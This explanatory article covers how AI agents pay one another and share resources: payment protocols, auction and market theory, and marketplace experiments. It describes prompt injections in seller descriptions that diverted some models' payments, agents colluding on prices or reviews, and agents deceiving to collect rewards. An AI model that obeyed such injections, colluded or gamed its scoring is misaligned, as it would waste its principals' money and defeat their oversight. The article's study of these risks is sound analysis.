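# Resource allocation and payments between cooperating AI agents

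## How AI agents buy from and pay one another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling a web service or making a payment, to carry out a task with little step-by-step human direction. Agents can now buy data, computing power and finished work over the internet, sometimes from other agents. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, describe a shift from "click-to-pay", where a person approves each purchase, to "decide-to-pay", where a person sets an aim and limits and software decides what to buy, from whom and when. In April 2026, they judged adoption to be early and limited, and noted that a person usually still reviews the final purchase.

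### Who acts for whom

For example, a property firm might give an agent 100 dollars to produce a report on rents in its city. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose money it spends. The agent is an orchestrator, because it splits up the job and hands out the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. It gives a research agent, also run by the firm, a budget of 40 dollars to find recent rental listings. The research agent discovers that the best listings belong to a stranger, whose agent sells them as files for 2 dollars each, and it buys a few files.

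A delegation tree records which agent gave work and spending authority to which, starting from the principal. Here the firm is at the root, with the orchestrator under it and the research agent under the orchestrator. If the research agent hired a helper to clean the data and let it spend 10 of the 40 dollars, the tree would gain another level. The stranger's agent is outside the tree because it works for a different principal and, although it receives some of the firm's money, has no authority to spend the rest.

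This job involves two different relationships. The orchestrator and the research agent have the same owner and share a budget. The firm can give them orders, read their logs and take back unspent money, and a payment between them only moves money within the firm. The firm's risk there is waste. The research agent and the stranger's agent have different owners and trade with each other. Each should get a good deal for its own principal, neither can inspect the other, and every extra dollar on the price goes from the firm to the stranger. A remedy that works inside one firm, such as an order from the orchestrator, may be useless between agents with different owners.

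### What agents buy, and how a price comes about

Much of what agents buy is digital and cheap. An agent may pay for calls to an AI model, computing time, data, or another agent's work. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gives the example of an agent that buys data piecemeal from a website. Agents can also buy physical services. Mastercard's (2026) launch announcement for a machine-payment service describes a hypothetical logistics agent that pays for freight, reserves a loading bay and buys temperature-monitoring data while a shipment is on the road. In another example from the announcement, a florist asks an agent for a web shop, and the request leads to purchases of a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages.

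Agents can set a price in several ways. A seller can post a price, which the buyer accepts or rejects. Two agents can negotiate, exchanging offers until they agree or one walks away. Agents can also bid in an auction, where a rule fixed in advance determines the winner and the amount due. An orchestrator can use any of these methods among its own sub-agents, with real money or internal credits, or it can assign the resource without using prices. Posted prices suit small purchases from strangers because the model calls needed to haggle over a one-cent file could easily cost more than the file.

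### One purchase over x402

The best-known protocol for such purchases is x402. A web service answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays to get the resource, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. The usual stablecoin is USDC. The protocol is named after status code 402 in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. The code means "Payment Required" and was almost unused for decades. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, built x402, which dates from May 2025. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation, with 40 members including Google, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, had taken over its development.

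A purchase normally involves a buyer, a seller and a facilitator, an intermediary that checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain, the shared public ledger that records transfers of the token. Coinbase describes the exchange in nine steps, several of which are messages between the seller and the facilitator. The purchase of one 2-dollar file of listings goes as follows.

1. **Request.** The research agent asks the stranger's server for the file, much as a browser asks for a page.
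2. **Terms.** The server replies with code 402 and a machine-readable list of terms. According to the *x402 Specification v2*, these include the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a time limit, which is 60 seconds in the specification's sample. A seller may accept several tokens or blockchains, and the buyer picks one.
3. **Signed authorisation.** The buyer's wallet software signs permission to move exactly 2 dollars from its own address to the seller's. The permission is valid only between two stated times and includes a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The agent sends its request again with the permission attached. No money has moved yet.
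4. **Verification.** The server forwards the permission to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the balance in the buyer's wallet, the amount, the time window and the match with the seller's terms, and then simulates the transfer. If everything passes, the server prepares the file but does not hand it over.
5. **Settlement.** The server asks the facilitator to settle, that is, to complete the transfer of money for this purchase. The facilitator relays the signed permission to the blockchain and, as Coinbase's *How x402 Works* adds, waits for confirmation. It then returns an identifier with which anyone can look up the transaction.
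6. **Delivery.** The server sends the file together with the settlement details.

The facilitator never holds the money. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, says the facilitator only checks and broadcasts a transaction the buyer has already signed, and that a seller can do without a facilitator.

Payment is not proven until step 5. At verification, the facilitator sees that the wallet holds enough money, but the specification describes no hold on that money, so a second agent using the same wallet could spend it before settlement. Settlement would then fail, and the seller would have prepared the file without being paid. Agents that share their owner's wallet can cause this failure without any of them misbehaving.

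None of the six steps proves that the file was any good. The buyer pays before it sees the contents, and the facilitator's standard functions cover verification, settlement and a list of supported payment methods, but not refunds. x402's optional *Signed Offers & Receipts* extension helps a little by having the seller sign its terms when it quotes them and a receipt when it delivers. The documentation recommends using both as evidence in disputes and as material for reputation systems. The receipt records the web address of the resource, the payer's wallet, the blockchain and the time, and the seller can add the transaction identifier. But it contains no description or fingerprint of what the seller sent, so a seller that delivered last year's rents or an empty table could issue the same receipt as an honest one.

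The basic scheme charges a fixed price. Coinbase lists two alternatives. In one, the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller takes only what the job used. In the other, the seller collects many payments and settles them in a batch. A maximum would suit work whose cost isn't known beforehand, such as most research, but hardly anyone seems to use it. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 259 resources offering this option in x402's main public catalogue as of June 2026. Of these, 185 came from a single address that had never settled a payment on Base, the blockchain the study examined most closely.

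They also point out that a blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment. One operator may run hundreds of wallets, so a transfer between two agents of the same firm can look just like a sale between strangers. This makes the economy hard to measure. Ling and colleagues counted about 137 million x402 settlements on Base in 280 days, most of them within groups of linked wallets.

### How the other protocols differ

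Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals mainly with permission, while x402 deals with moving the money. AP2 records permission in mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and within which limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two of them. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they sign the finished order. Otherwise, they sign constraints in advance, and the agent later signs a particular order with its own key. The merchant and payment companies then check that order against the constraints. AP2 works with any payment method.

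AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code to make those checks, whatever language model does the shopping. Davidovic and Tourpe argue for the same division. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they would let it plan and choose but leave authorisation and settlement to fixed rules. AP2 does not yet cover the delegation tree. The firm could sign a mandate for its orchestrator, but passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is out of scope in version 0.2, so the orchestrator has no standard way to authorise the research agent to spend 40 dollars of the budget. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 mandates are also an optional extension in the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard for shopping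 by agents.

The Machine Payments Protocol, or MPP, is much closer to x402. The payment processor Stripe and Tempo, which runs a blockchain network for stablecoin payments, published it on 18 March 2026 and submitted it to the internet's main standards body, the IETF, as an individual draft, according to API Evangelist's *Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*. As in x402, the server answers the first request with a 402 reply, the client authorises payment and sends a second request, and the server returns the resource with a receipt, according to Stripe's *MPP*. The two protocols differ in the ways to pay. MPP's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins on Tempo, bank cards and Lightning, a network for small bitcoin payments, as already in production.

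That choice matters for small sums because Stripe's *Machine payments* sets a minimum of 50 cents for a card payment and one cent for a stablecoin payment. A buyer could therefore use a card for the 2-dollar file but not for a single 3-cent listing. In an MPP "session", a seller can charge fractions of a cent as the work proceeds, as long as the final settlement is at least one cent. Stripe also lets sellers make refunds, so an unhappy buyer can ask for one. The contrast with x402 may not last, since the x402 Foundation intends to support cards as well.

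Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June 2026. The principal first approves a spending limit, backed by a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit, and a program on a blockchain records the approval. The agent then pays with vouchers, which sellers can verify without a blockchain transaction for each purchase. Sellers submit their vouchers in batches and choose whether to receive ordinary currency or stablecoins. Mastercard backs a guarantee of settlement, so a seller takes less risk than one who prepares a file after only an x402 balance check. The guarantee covers the seller's payment and doesn't help a buyer who receives a useless file. Mastercard's product page still describes its partners as testing priority uses and working out common rules.

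These systems can complement one another as well as compete. Stripe and Mastercard both belong to the x402 Foundation, and Tempo says it is working with Mastercard to make Mastercard's service compatible with MPP. A firm could plausibly use an AP2 mandate to set what its agent may buy and one of the other systems to pay.

### Three problems in one 100-dollar job

The firm can get a bad result for its money even if every payment in the rent report goes through without a technical fault.

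Someone has to decide how to divide the money. Suppose 20 dollars remain. The research agent requests the money to buy ten more files, and a forecasting agent requests it to rent computing time. The better choice depends on how much each use would improve the report, and the two sub-agents probably know more about that than the orchestrator does. But if the firm scores each of them on its own part of the work, each has a reason to exaggerate. The orchestrator can assign the money directly, hold an auction or set a price. Each method relies on different information and can be manipulated in different ways.

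Agents may also collude, meaning that they coordinate to gain something at the expense of customers, principals or a rule they were given. When three strangers' agents sell similar listings, competition should keep the price near 2 dollars. If all three ask 4 and none undercuts the others, the firm pays double. They may do this without ever exchanging a message, since sellers' agents can read one another's prices in the Bazaar, the discovery service in the x402 specification where buyers look up sellers. Reviewers can collude as well. Because no payment protocol checks quality, the orchestrator might pay a reviewing agent to inspect each file. If the reviewer approves whatever the research agent submits, and the research agent gives it good marks in return, the firm has paid for a review that doesn't screen out bad files. This can happen even when the firm owns both agents.

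A group of agents can overspend even when each agent keeps to its own limit. Suppose an orchestrator with a budget of 100 dollars allows three sub-agents 40 dollars each, assuming that none will need the full amount. If all three use it, the firm has spent 120 dollars. If sub-agents may also hire agents of their own with fresh allowances, paid work triggers more paid work. This growth in the group's total spending is a spending cascade, and it can happen without any single purchase looking wrong. The x402 specification leaves budget management to whoever builds the buying side. The seller's server receives a wallet address and a valid signature for 2 dollars, which don't show how much of the budget is left. Payment products do offer spending limits, but a limit on one wallet or mandate restrains the whole group only if the whole group has to pay through it.

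Each kind of evidence on these problems has its own strengths and limits. A theorem or a proof about a budget holds wherever its assumptions do, but real agents may not meet those assumptions. Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see whether prices or spending follow, though the markets are artificial and the models are soon out of date. Payment records come from real transactions but seldom show who controlled a wallet or the reason for a payment. Product documents are the best source for what a company says its controls do, but they are poor evidence of whether those controls hold when many agents spend at once.

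## Theory: dividing resources by command, auction or price

Computer scientists were dividing scarce resources among programs long before AI agents had money to spend. Every operating system chooses which program runs next, and from the 1980s researchers proposed letting programs make part of these choices themselves through bids, auctions and prices. Most of the theory for agents that share a budget or trade with strangers still comes from this work.

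### Command

The simplest method is a central planner. The orchestrator, or whatever program controls the resource, collects requests and assigns the resource itself. It usually aims for an efficient allocation, the one with the greatest total value to the agents involved. Suppose a GPU has two free hours. Agent A has a job worth 10 dollars that needs both hours, and a single hour is worth nothing to it. Agents B and C each want one hour, which is worth 4 dollars to each of them. The efficient allocation gives both hours to A, because 10 dollars is more than the 8 dollars that B and C would gain together. Economists also use a weaker standard, Pareto optimality, under which no agent could do better without another doing worse. If no money changes hands, giving the hours to B and C would also be Pareto optimal.

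A planner that has those numbers needs no auction, but they are hard to get. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) argued in *Spawn* that data in a large network is too scattered and changes too fast for a central controller to see enough of it to plan in detail. A planner without the numbers can follow a fixed rule, but agents can exploit fixed rules. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, give the example of a round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. A process can get more turns by starting other processes. Similarly, if an orchestrator split its budget equally among all the sub-agents asking for money, a sub-agent that could recruit helpers could get a larger share by having them ask too.

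### Bidding for tasks without prices

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gives part of the decision to the machines that would do the work. A machine with a task to hand out acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements they have received and bid on a task that suits them. The manager ranks the bids and can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory one arrives. The winner may split up its task and announce the parts, which produces a hierarchy much like a delegation tree. If a manager terminates a contract, the contractor also stops every subcontract under it.

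Smith simulated the protocol on a network that tracks vehicle traffic. Managers with plenty of processing power but no sensors looked for sensors of several types, spread across their area. The sensor machines looked for the nearest manager, to keep communication easy. Each side applied its own test without needing the other's.

None of these bids contained a price. One sample bid gives the bidder's position and lists its three sensors. Smith doubted that a single number could rank tasks properly, because that assumes all machines agree on what is important and that importance has only one dimension. Enterprise, a later scheduler, used a similar sequence of announcements, bids and awards. Waldspurger and colleagues point out that without prices, its users could not weigh a fast, expensive machine against a slow, cheap one.

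The protocol also relies on honest bids. A sensor machine in Smith's simulation gains nothing by winning a contract, so it has no reason to falsely claim to have a fourth sensor. A sub-agent would have a reason to lie if its owner scored it by the number of tasks it won, and a stranger's agent that gets paid for each task has a stronger reason.

### Auctions that reward honest bids

The right payment rule can make an auction truthful, meaning that each agent does best by reporting its real values, whatever the others report. Ausubel and Milgrom (2006), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, credit the economist William Vickrey with showing this in 1961. Under his rule for a single item, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

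Suppose an hour of computing is worth 5 dollars to an agent, and the winner of the auction pays the second-highest bid. If the best rival bid is 3 dollars, any higher bid wins the hour for 3 dollars. Bidding less than 5 can't lower that price, but it could lose the agent the auction and a gain of 2 dollars. If the best rival bid is 7 dollars, the agent would have to pay 7 dollars to win something worth 5. Bidding 5 avoids both mistakes. When winners pay their own bids, agents try to guess the next-highest bid and go just above it. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) regard this guessing as effort that doesn't benefit the system.

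The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the idea to several items and combinations of items. Every agent reports what each possible allocation is worth to it. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the greatest total reported value, and each winner pays the value its presence costs the others:

payment = (the most the others could have in total without this agent) − (what the others have in total in the chosen allocation)

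The agent can't influence the first amount, so its net gain is its own value plus the value the others get, minus a constant. The auctioneer maximises that sum when the reports are honest, so an agent can't gain by lying.

In the GPU example, B and C would get 8 dollars of value between them if A were absent, and they get nothing when A wins. A therefore pays 8 dollars for hours worth 10 dollars to it. B and C can win the hours instead if each claims that an hour is worth 10 dollars.

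| Bids | Winners | Payments | Real value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: A 10 for the pair, B 4, C 4 | A | A pays 8 | 10 |
| B bids 10, the others are honest | B and C | B pays 6, C pays 0 | 8 |
| B and C both bid 10, A is honest | B and C | B pays 0, C pays 0 | 8 |

When B and C both exaggerate, B's presence doesn't seem to reduce the value the others get. Without B, the best total for A and C would be 10, and with B there, C still gets the 10 it claimed. The same reasoning applies to C, so B and C each get an hour free, and the hours go to the less valuable jobs.

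Truthfulness protects only against lies that an agent tells alone. If B alone exaggerated, it would pay 6 for an hour worth 4. Once the pact exists, however, neither agent gains by leaving it. As long as C bids 10, B gets its hour free whether it bids 4 or 10. C still risks having to pay 6 if B returns to an honest bid.

Ausubel and Milgrom list such collusion by losing bidders among the weaknesses of VCG. Another is that a single bidder can profit from using several identities. An agent that wants two separate hours, worth 4 dollars each, could enter as both B and C, bid 10 under each name and get both hours for nothing. This would be easy where one operator can run hundreds of wallets. Revenue can also be low or zero, and can fall when more bidders arrive. If B and C really valued an hour at 10 each, the seller would earn nothing, whereas with only A and B present the winner would pay 10.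 These problems arise because one hour is useless to A without the other. VCG is much safer when every bidder treats the items as substitutes.

How much the pact matters depends on who owns the agents. If one firm owns the GPU and all three agents, A's 8 dollars would have stayed inside the firm, so the firm loses only the 2 dollars by which A's job was worth more than the other two. If the firm sells GPU time to agents owned by others, it loses the 8 dollars A would have paid.

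### Markets inside a computer

Miller and Drexler proposed running whole computer systems as markets, an approach they called agoric, after *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Owners of processors and storage charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves, perhaps plus a royalty, and the final user pays for everything. A program then needs only the simple rule of producing something when its price exceeds the cost of the inputs. In a working market this rule serves everyone, because an input's price reflects its value in other uses. For instance, a program deciding whether to store a result can compare the rent on the storage with the cost of recomputing the result whenever someone asks for it.

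Their companion paper addresses the problem that a program must be running to raise its bid but can't run until it wins. Drexler and Miller compare this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". In their solution, bids rise automatically at a rate chosen in advance, so a program with enough money eventually runs however busy the machine is.

Waldspurger and colleagues built a working market, Spawn, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It sold slices of time on idle workstations, typically a minute long, in second-price auctions. Each application received a steady income and passed it down a tree of tasks. The managers in the tree could divide the money in any proportion but couldn't create more. An application could spread to more machines when prices were low and had to use fewer when prices rose.

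The market worked fairly well. With one-minute slices, Spawn did about 90% of the work that the same machines could ideally have done without it. In a simulation of 64 machines, three applications with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 got machine time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. An urgent task with 70% of the income on a six-machine network got about 60% of the machine time. Prices were less steady. In a separate test of one repeated auction, where three bidders received 1, 2 and 3 dollars per round, the price averaged 6 dollars but kept swinging between 3 and 8.

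In the tests of fair division, each task bid all the money it had, so the second-price rule can't have led them to bid their true values. The auctions mostly divided machine time according to income. Waldspurger and colleagues noticed that the average price in a repeated auction approaches the bidders' combined income, so a system could skip the auction and divide the machine in proportion to income. That would give a steadier price with less overhead.

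### Prices that balance supply and demand

*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) uses prices to coordinate agents that know little about one another. Its method computes a competitive equilibrium, which is a set of prices and an allocation in which every agent makes its best choice, taking the prices as given, and demand for each good equals supply. A buyer's best choice is its favorite bundle among those it can afford, and a producer's is its most profitable plan. In the original GPU example, 4.50 dollars an hour is an equilibrium price. A gains 1 dollar by buying both hours for 9, B and C would each lose 50 cents by buying, and no hour is left over.

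Under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium exists and is Pareto optimal. Any Pareto-optimal allocation can also arise as an equilibrium if someone first redistributes what the agents own. But the assumptions exclude all-or-nothing demands like A's, and the GPU example has an equilibrium only because of the particular values chosen. Suppose C drops out and B now values an hour at 6 dollars. Giving A both hours is still efficient, but no hourly price sells exactly two hours. A will pay at most 5 dollars an hour for the pair, and B will pay at most 6 for one hour, so they demand three hours in total at prices below 5, one between 5 and 6, and none above 6. A VCG auction can allocate the hours efficiently because it accepts a bid for the pair as a package, so A wins both hours and pays 6 dollars in total.

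Finding equilibrium prices is a further problem. In the classic procedure, an auctioneer announces prices, agents reply with the quantities they want, and each price moves in proportion to the gap:

new price = old price + α × (demand − supply)

Here α is a positive number that sets the step size. The process may not settle down, but it does if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Data and the computing time to analyse it could easily fail this condition, since an agent that can't afford the data has less use for the computing time.

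Wellman tested his WALRAS system on a transport network with four locations. Two shippers each had to move 10 units of cargo, in opposite directions, and their possible routes shared one link. The cost per unit rose with traffic. When the shippers paid the average cost of each link, neither took full account of the congestion it caused the other, and the total cost was 1143. Wellman then added carriers, agents that sell transport at marginal cost (the extra cost of one more unit), and the total fell to the minimum, 1136. The example shows that agents responding to prices can match a planner's best result, but the saving was only about 0.6%, so it is weaker evidence that correcting prices is worth much.

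### When one owner needs prices

Agents with different owners have to trade, but a firm that owns all its agents can choose.

The case for prices starts with the fact that sub-agents can't easily pass on everything they know about their own work. To allocate resources centrally, a firm with thousands of sub-agents would have to collect and compare thousands of reports while conditions kept changing. A price condenses this information into a number that each agent can compare with its own situation. Miller and Drexler took this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek and expected computer systems to become too complex for central planning. They saw a use for prices even when one person owns everything and the money merely circulates, because the accounts can still guide decisions about what is worth running.

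There is also a strong case for command, which Miller and Drexler take seriously. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Part of the answer is that buying and selling require advertising, negotiation, accounting and trust, most of which a firm can replace with an instruction. Even Smith's protocol lets a manager that knows the right machine award it the contract without taking bids.

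Agents of one firm can also share the firm's goal, unless the firm scores each on its own results. Such scoring can reward faked work as well as exaggerated requests. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that advanced agents may deceive to collect rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. VCG wouldn't prevent this, since it discourages lies about what a resource is worth but not lies about the work. A truthful auction inside a firm may thus be an elaborate fix for a problem created by the firm's own scoring. Spawn's designers allowed for shared goals by letting tasks from one application mark each other as friendly, so that the auctions didn't treat them as competitors.

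Whether a market is worthwhile depends largely on scale. Miller and Drexler expected the smallest programs to do without accounts, because even simple accounting would use more resources than it saved. Somewhat larger programs would keep accounts to guide planning but wouldn't negotiate, and bargaining would be worthwhile only for the largest. By that standard, the rent report hardly needs a market, because an orchestrator with two sub-agents and 20 dollars left can ask each what it would do with the money and then decide. Prices look more useful when hundreds of tasks from many teams compete for the same GPUs. Even then, the firm could tell its agents what a GPU hour is worth elsewhere without letting them keep any profit. This would give them much of the information that a market provides, with less incentive to cheat.

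### A partly separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are mainly concerned with markets among agents that serve many different people. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. Such an economy may be created deliberately or emerge by accident. It is more permeable the more easily events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a vast and permeable one to emerge by accident unless something changes. Payments in dollar stablecoins seem to fit that forecast, since the agents' money is also worth dollars outside the agent market.

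They would rather partly insulate agent markets from the ordinary economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, with rules and some human oversight wherever people exchange it for ordinary money. They worry about something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices whose main suspected cause is automated trading. They don't want complete isolation, because an agent that could buy nothing from people or ordinary businesses would be of little use.

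In such a market, auctions could allocate computing power, data and places in a queue. Tomašev and colleagues base their design on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user starts with the same amount of agent currency, and the users' agents bid for what their users want most. The result should pass an envy test, which requires that no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own. A competitive equilibrium with equal budgets passes this test because anyone who preferred another user's purchases could have bought them for the same money.

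This aim differs from the efficiency of a VCG auction in dollars, where a richer user can outbid a poorer one who needs the resource more. With equal budgets, a bid reflects how much a user wants one thing compared with other things. If two agents want the same holiday accommodation, one can let the other have it in return for agent currency, then spend that currency on something its user cares about more.

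Giving agents equal budgets doesn't guarantee that they compete on equal terms. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. Such assistants might also bid more cleverly with the same budget. People who don't have an agent, or don't want to use one, would need another way to have their preferences counted. Equal budgets also tempt people to pose as several users, so the proposal includes credentials showing that each account belongs to a distinct human.

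Under any budget rule, malicious websites could also trick agents into spending, negotiations could expose a user's private preferences, and automation could displace workers. The paper recommends automated monitors that can freeze an agent or a transaction, with human experts reviewing the hardest cases. It reports no trial of the whole scheme and calls for small pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy.

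### What language-model agents may not satisfy

A VCG bidder has to know what every relevant allocation is worth to it. A language model might value ten more rental listings at 6 dollars now and 15 dollars a minute later. Even if it reported each value truthfully, the auction would then allocate resources according to noise. The auction proposal by Tomašev and colleagues depends on agents understanding their users deeply and having precise instructions. They also suggest that higher bids may need extra approval.

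The proof that honest bidding is the best strategy also assumes that bidders benefit from the money they save. A sub-agent whose 40-dollar allowance expires at the end of the job has no use for savings so, like a task in Spawn, it might as well bid everything. The firm could reward saving, but that would add another measure for the agent to game.

Competitive equilibrium requires agents to take prices as given, and Wellman could program his agents to do so. A language model selling data may instead account for the effect of its own offer on the price. According to cartel theory, fear of later retaliation can also keep prices high when the same few sellers meet repeatedly.

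Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that agents decide independently. B and C would ordinarily have to find each other and agree before they could both bid 10. But two copies of one language model with similar instructions might settle on the same exaggeration without communicating. Similarity can also cause trouble among honest agents. When Wellman ran his agents in step, they all overcorrected for the last imbalance and prices oscillated. Waldspurger and colleagues suspected that human markets are stable partly because the people in them differ.

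Markets may not need sophisticated traders, though. Miller and Drexler cite laboratory auctions in which people could only make and accept offers, without knowing anyone else's preferences. Prices still moved quickly to the level economic theory considers optimal, and software traders with simple decision rules did about as well. A firm could therefore use a language model only to estimate value and leave the bidding to a short, predictable program. The program would bid as the theory requires, but it could not correct a bad estimate.

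## Experiments on agents that trade and share resources

Researchers have put language models into small markets to test how well they estimate value and act on it. The models can buy well when comparing only a few good options. They do worse when sorting through many offers, and worse still when several models depend on the same limited resource.

### Choosing a seller

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages the businesses it finds, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The researchers invented every menu and price, so they can work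 out the best purchase for each customer.

They measure success by the customer's gain:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs 11 dollars on average, and also wants live music. Getting both is worth 22 dollars. If a restaurant charges 10 dollars and has live music, the customer gains 12 dollars. If it has no music, the customer loses 10 dollars.

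When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they wrote their own search queries and paged through the results. Even then, the leading commercial models beat a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored amenities, so asking questions before paying seems to have been worth the effort.

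Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it saw, but models that explored more didn't generally make better purchases.

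This may be partly because agents tend to buy from whoever answers first. In a test with three competing proposals, the models picked the first one they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it every time in some conditions. The least biased result was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. Position in the search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

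Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their offers. These percentages don't measure how much money the bias costs. Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible if later ones are unlikely to be much better, but it becomes expensive when prices vary. Suppose that in the rent-report example one seller of listings answers instantly and charges 3 dollars a file, while two slower sellers charge 2. A research agent with this bias would pay 30 dollars for ten files instead of 20. The losses could plausibly add up along a chain of purchases, although the experiment had no such chains. If the fast seller's agent buys its raw data just as carelessly, the seller's costs rise too, and it may pass them on.

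The researchers also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection (text written to look like an instruction to the customer's agent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest injection swayed Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. In a delegation tree, one such agent could lose the money, and the orchestrator above it would probably see a completed purchase without ever reading the description that caused it.

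These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The market is also static, so nobody learns from a bad purchase and sellers don't build reputations. Results in a real market could be better or worse. A real market may punish a business that lies, but real profits also give people a reason to invent better tricks than the few the researchers wrote.

### When one side has the better agent

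Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and their belongings, so the participants, unlike invented customers, could have opinions about what their agents bought. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

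Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to be Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, with employees later exchanging the goods in person. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

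Many of the same items sold in several markets, so Anthropic could estimate how each side's model affected the price. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus represented the seller and $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. These estimates may overstate Opus's effect on price somewhat, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

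Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about 6 dollars more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the price difference was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to find a buyer, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The group is too small to rule out that people notice a little. Still, participants could compare the results of all four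 markets side by side, which an ordinary customer can't do.

A firm with a weak agent could lose money both when buying and when selling, for example if the agent buys raw data, cleans it and sells the result. At the average effects in Project Deal, where the average item cost about 20 dollars, the weaker model would cost the firm a total of 5.13 dollars on one purchase and one sale. This estimate is inferred from trades in second-hand goods, and the proportions may not carry over to data. Posted prices, as in x402, also leave less to haggle over. If the buying and selling agents belonged to the same firm, the loss would cancel out.

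Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group. The traders were colleagues who expected to meet when they handed over the goods, and nobody was selling for a living. Such a market can't show how an ordinary buyer's agent would fare against agents that a company had tuned for profit, or how often strangers would fail to deliver.

### Drawing on a common pool

Agents can also waste resources without buying anything from one another. A common-pool resource is one that several users can draw on, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. In the standard example, a fishery, a fisher who catches an extra ton of fish keeps all the income but bears only part of the damage to next year's stock. If every fisher reasons this way, together they may ruin a fishery that could have supported them all. This outcome is often called the tragedy of the commons. The political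 scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can avoid it by monitoring the use of shared resources and applying graduated penalties.

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents repeatedly share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. They tested models that are now several generations old. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), only a small fraction of those models sustained the resource, and the rest failed mostly because they reasoned poorly about the long-term effects of taking too much.

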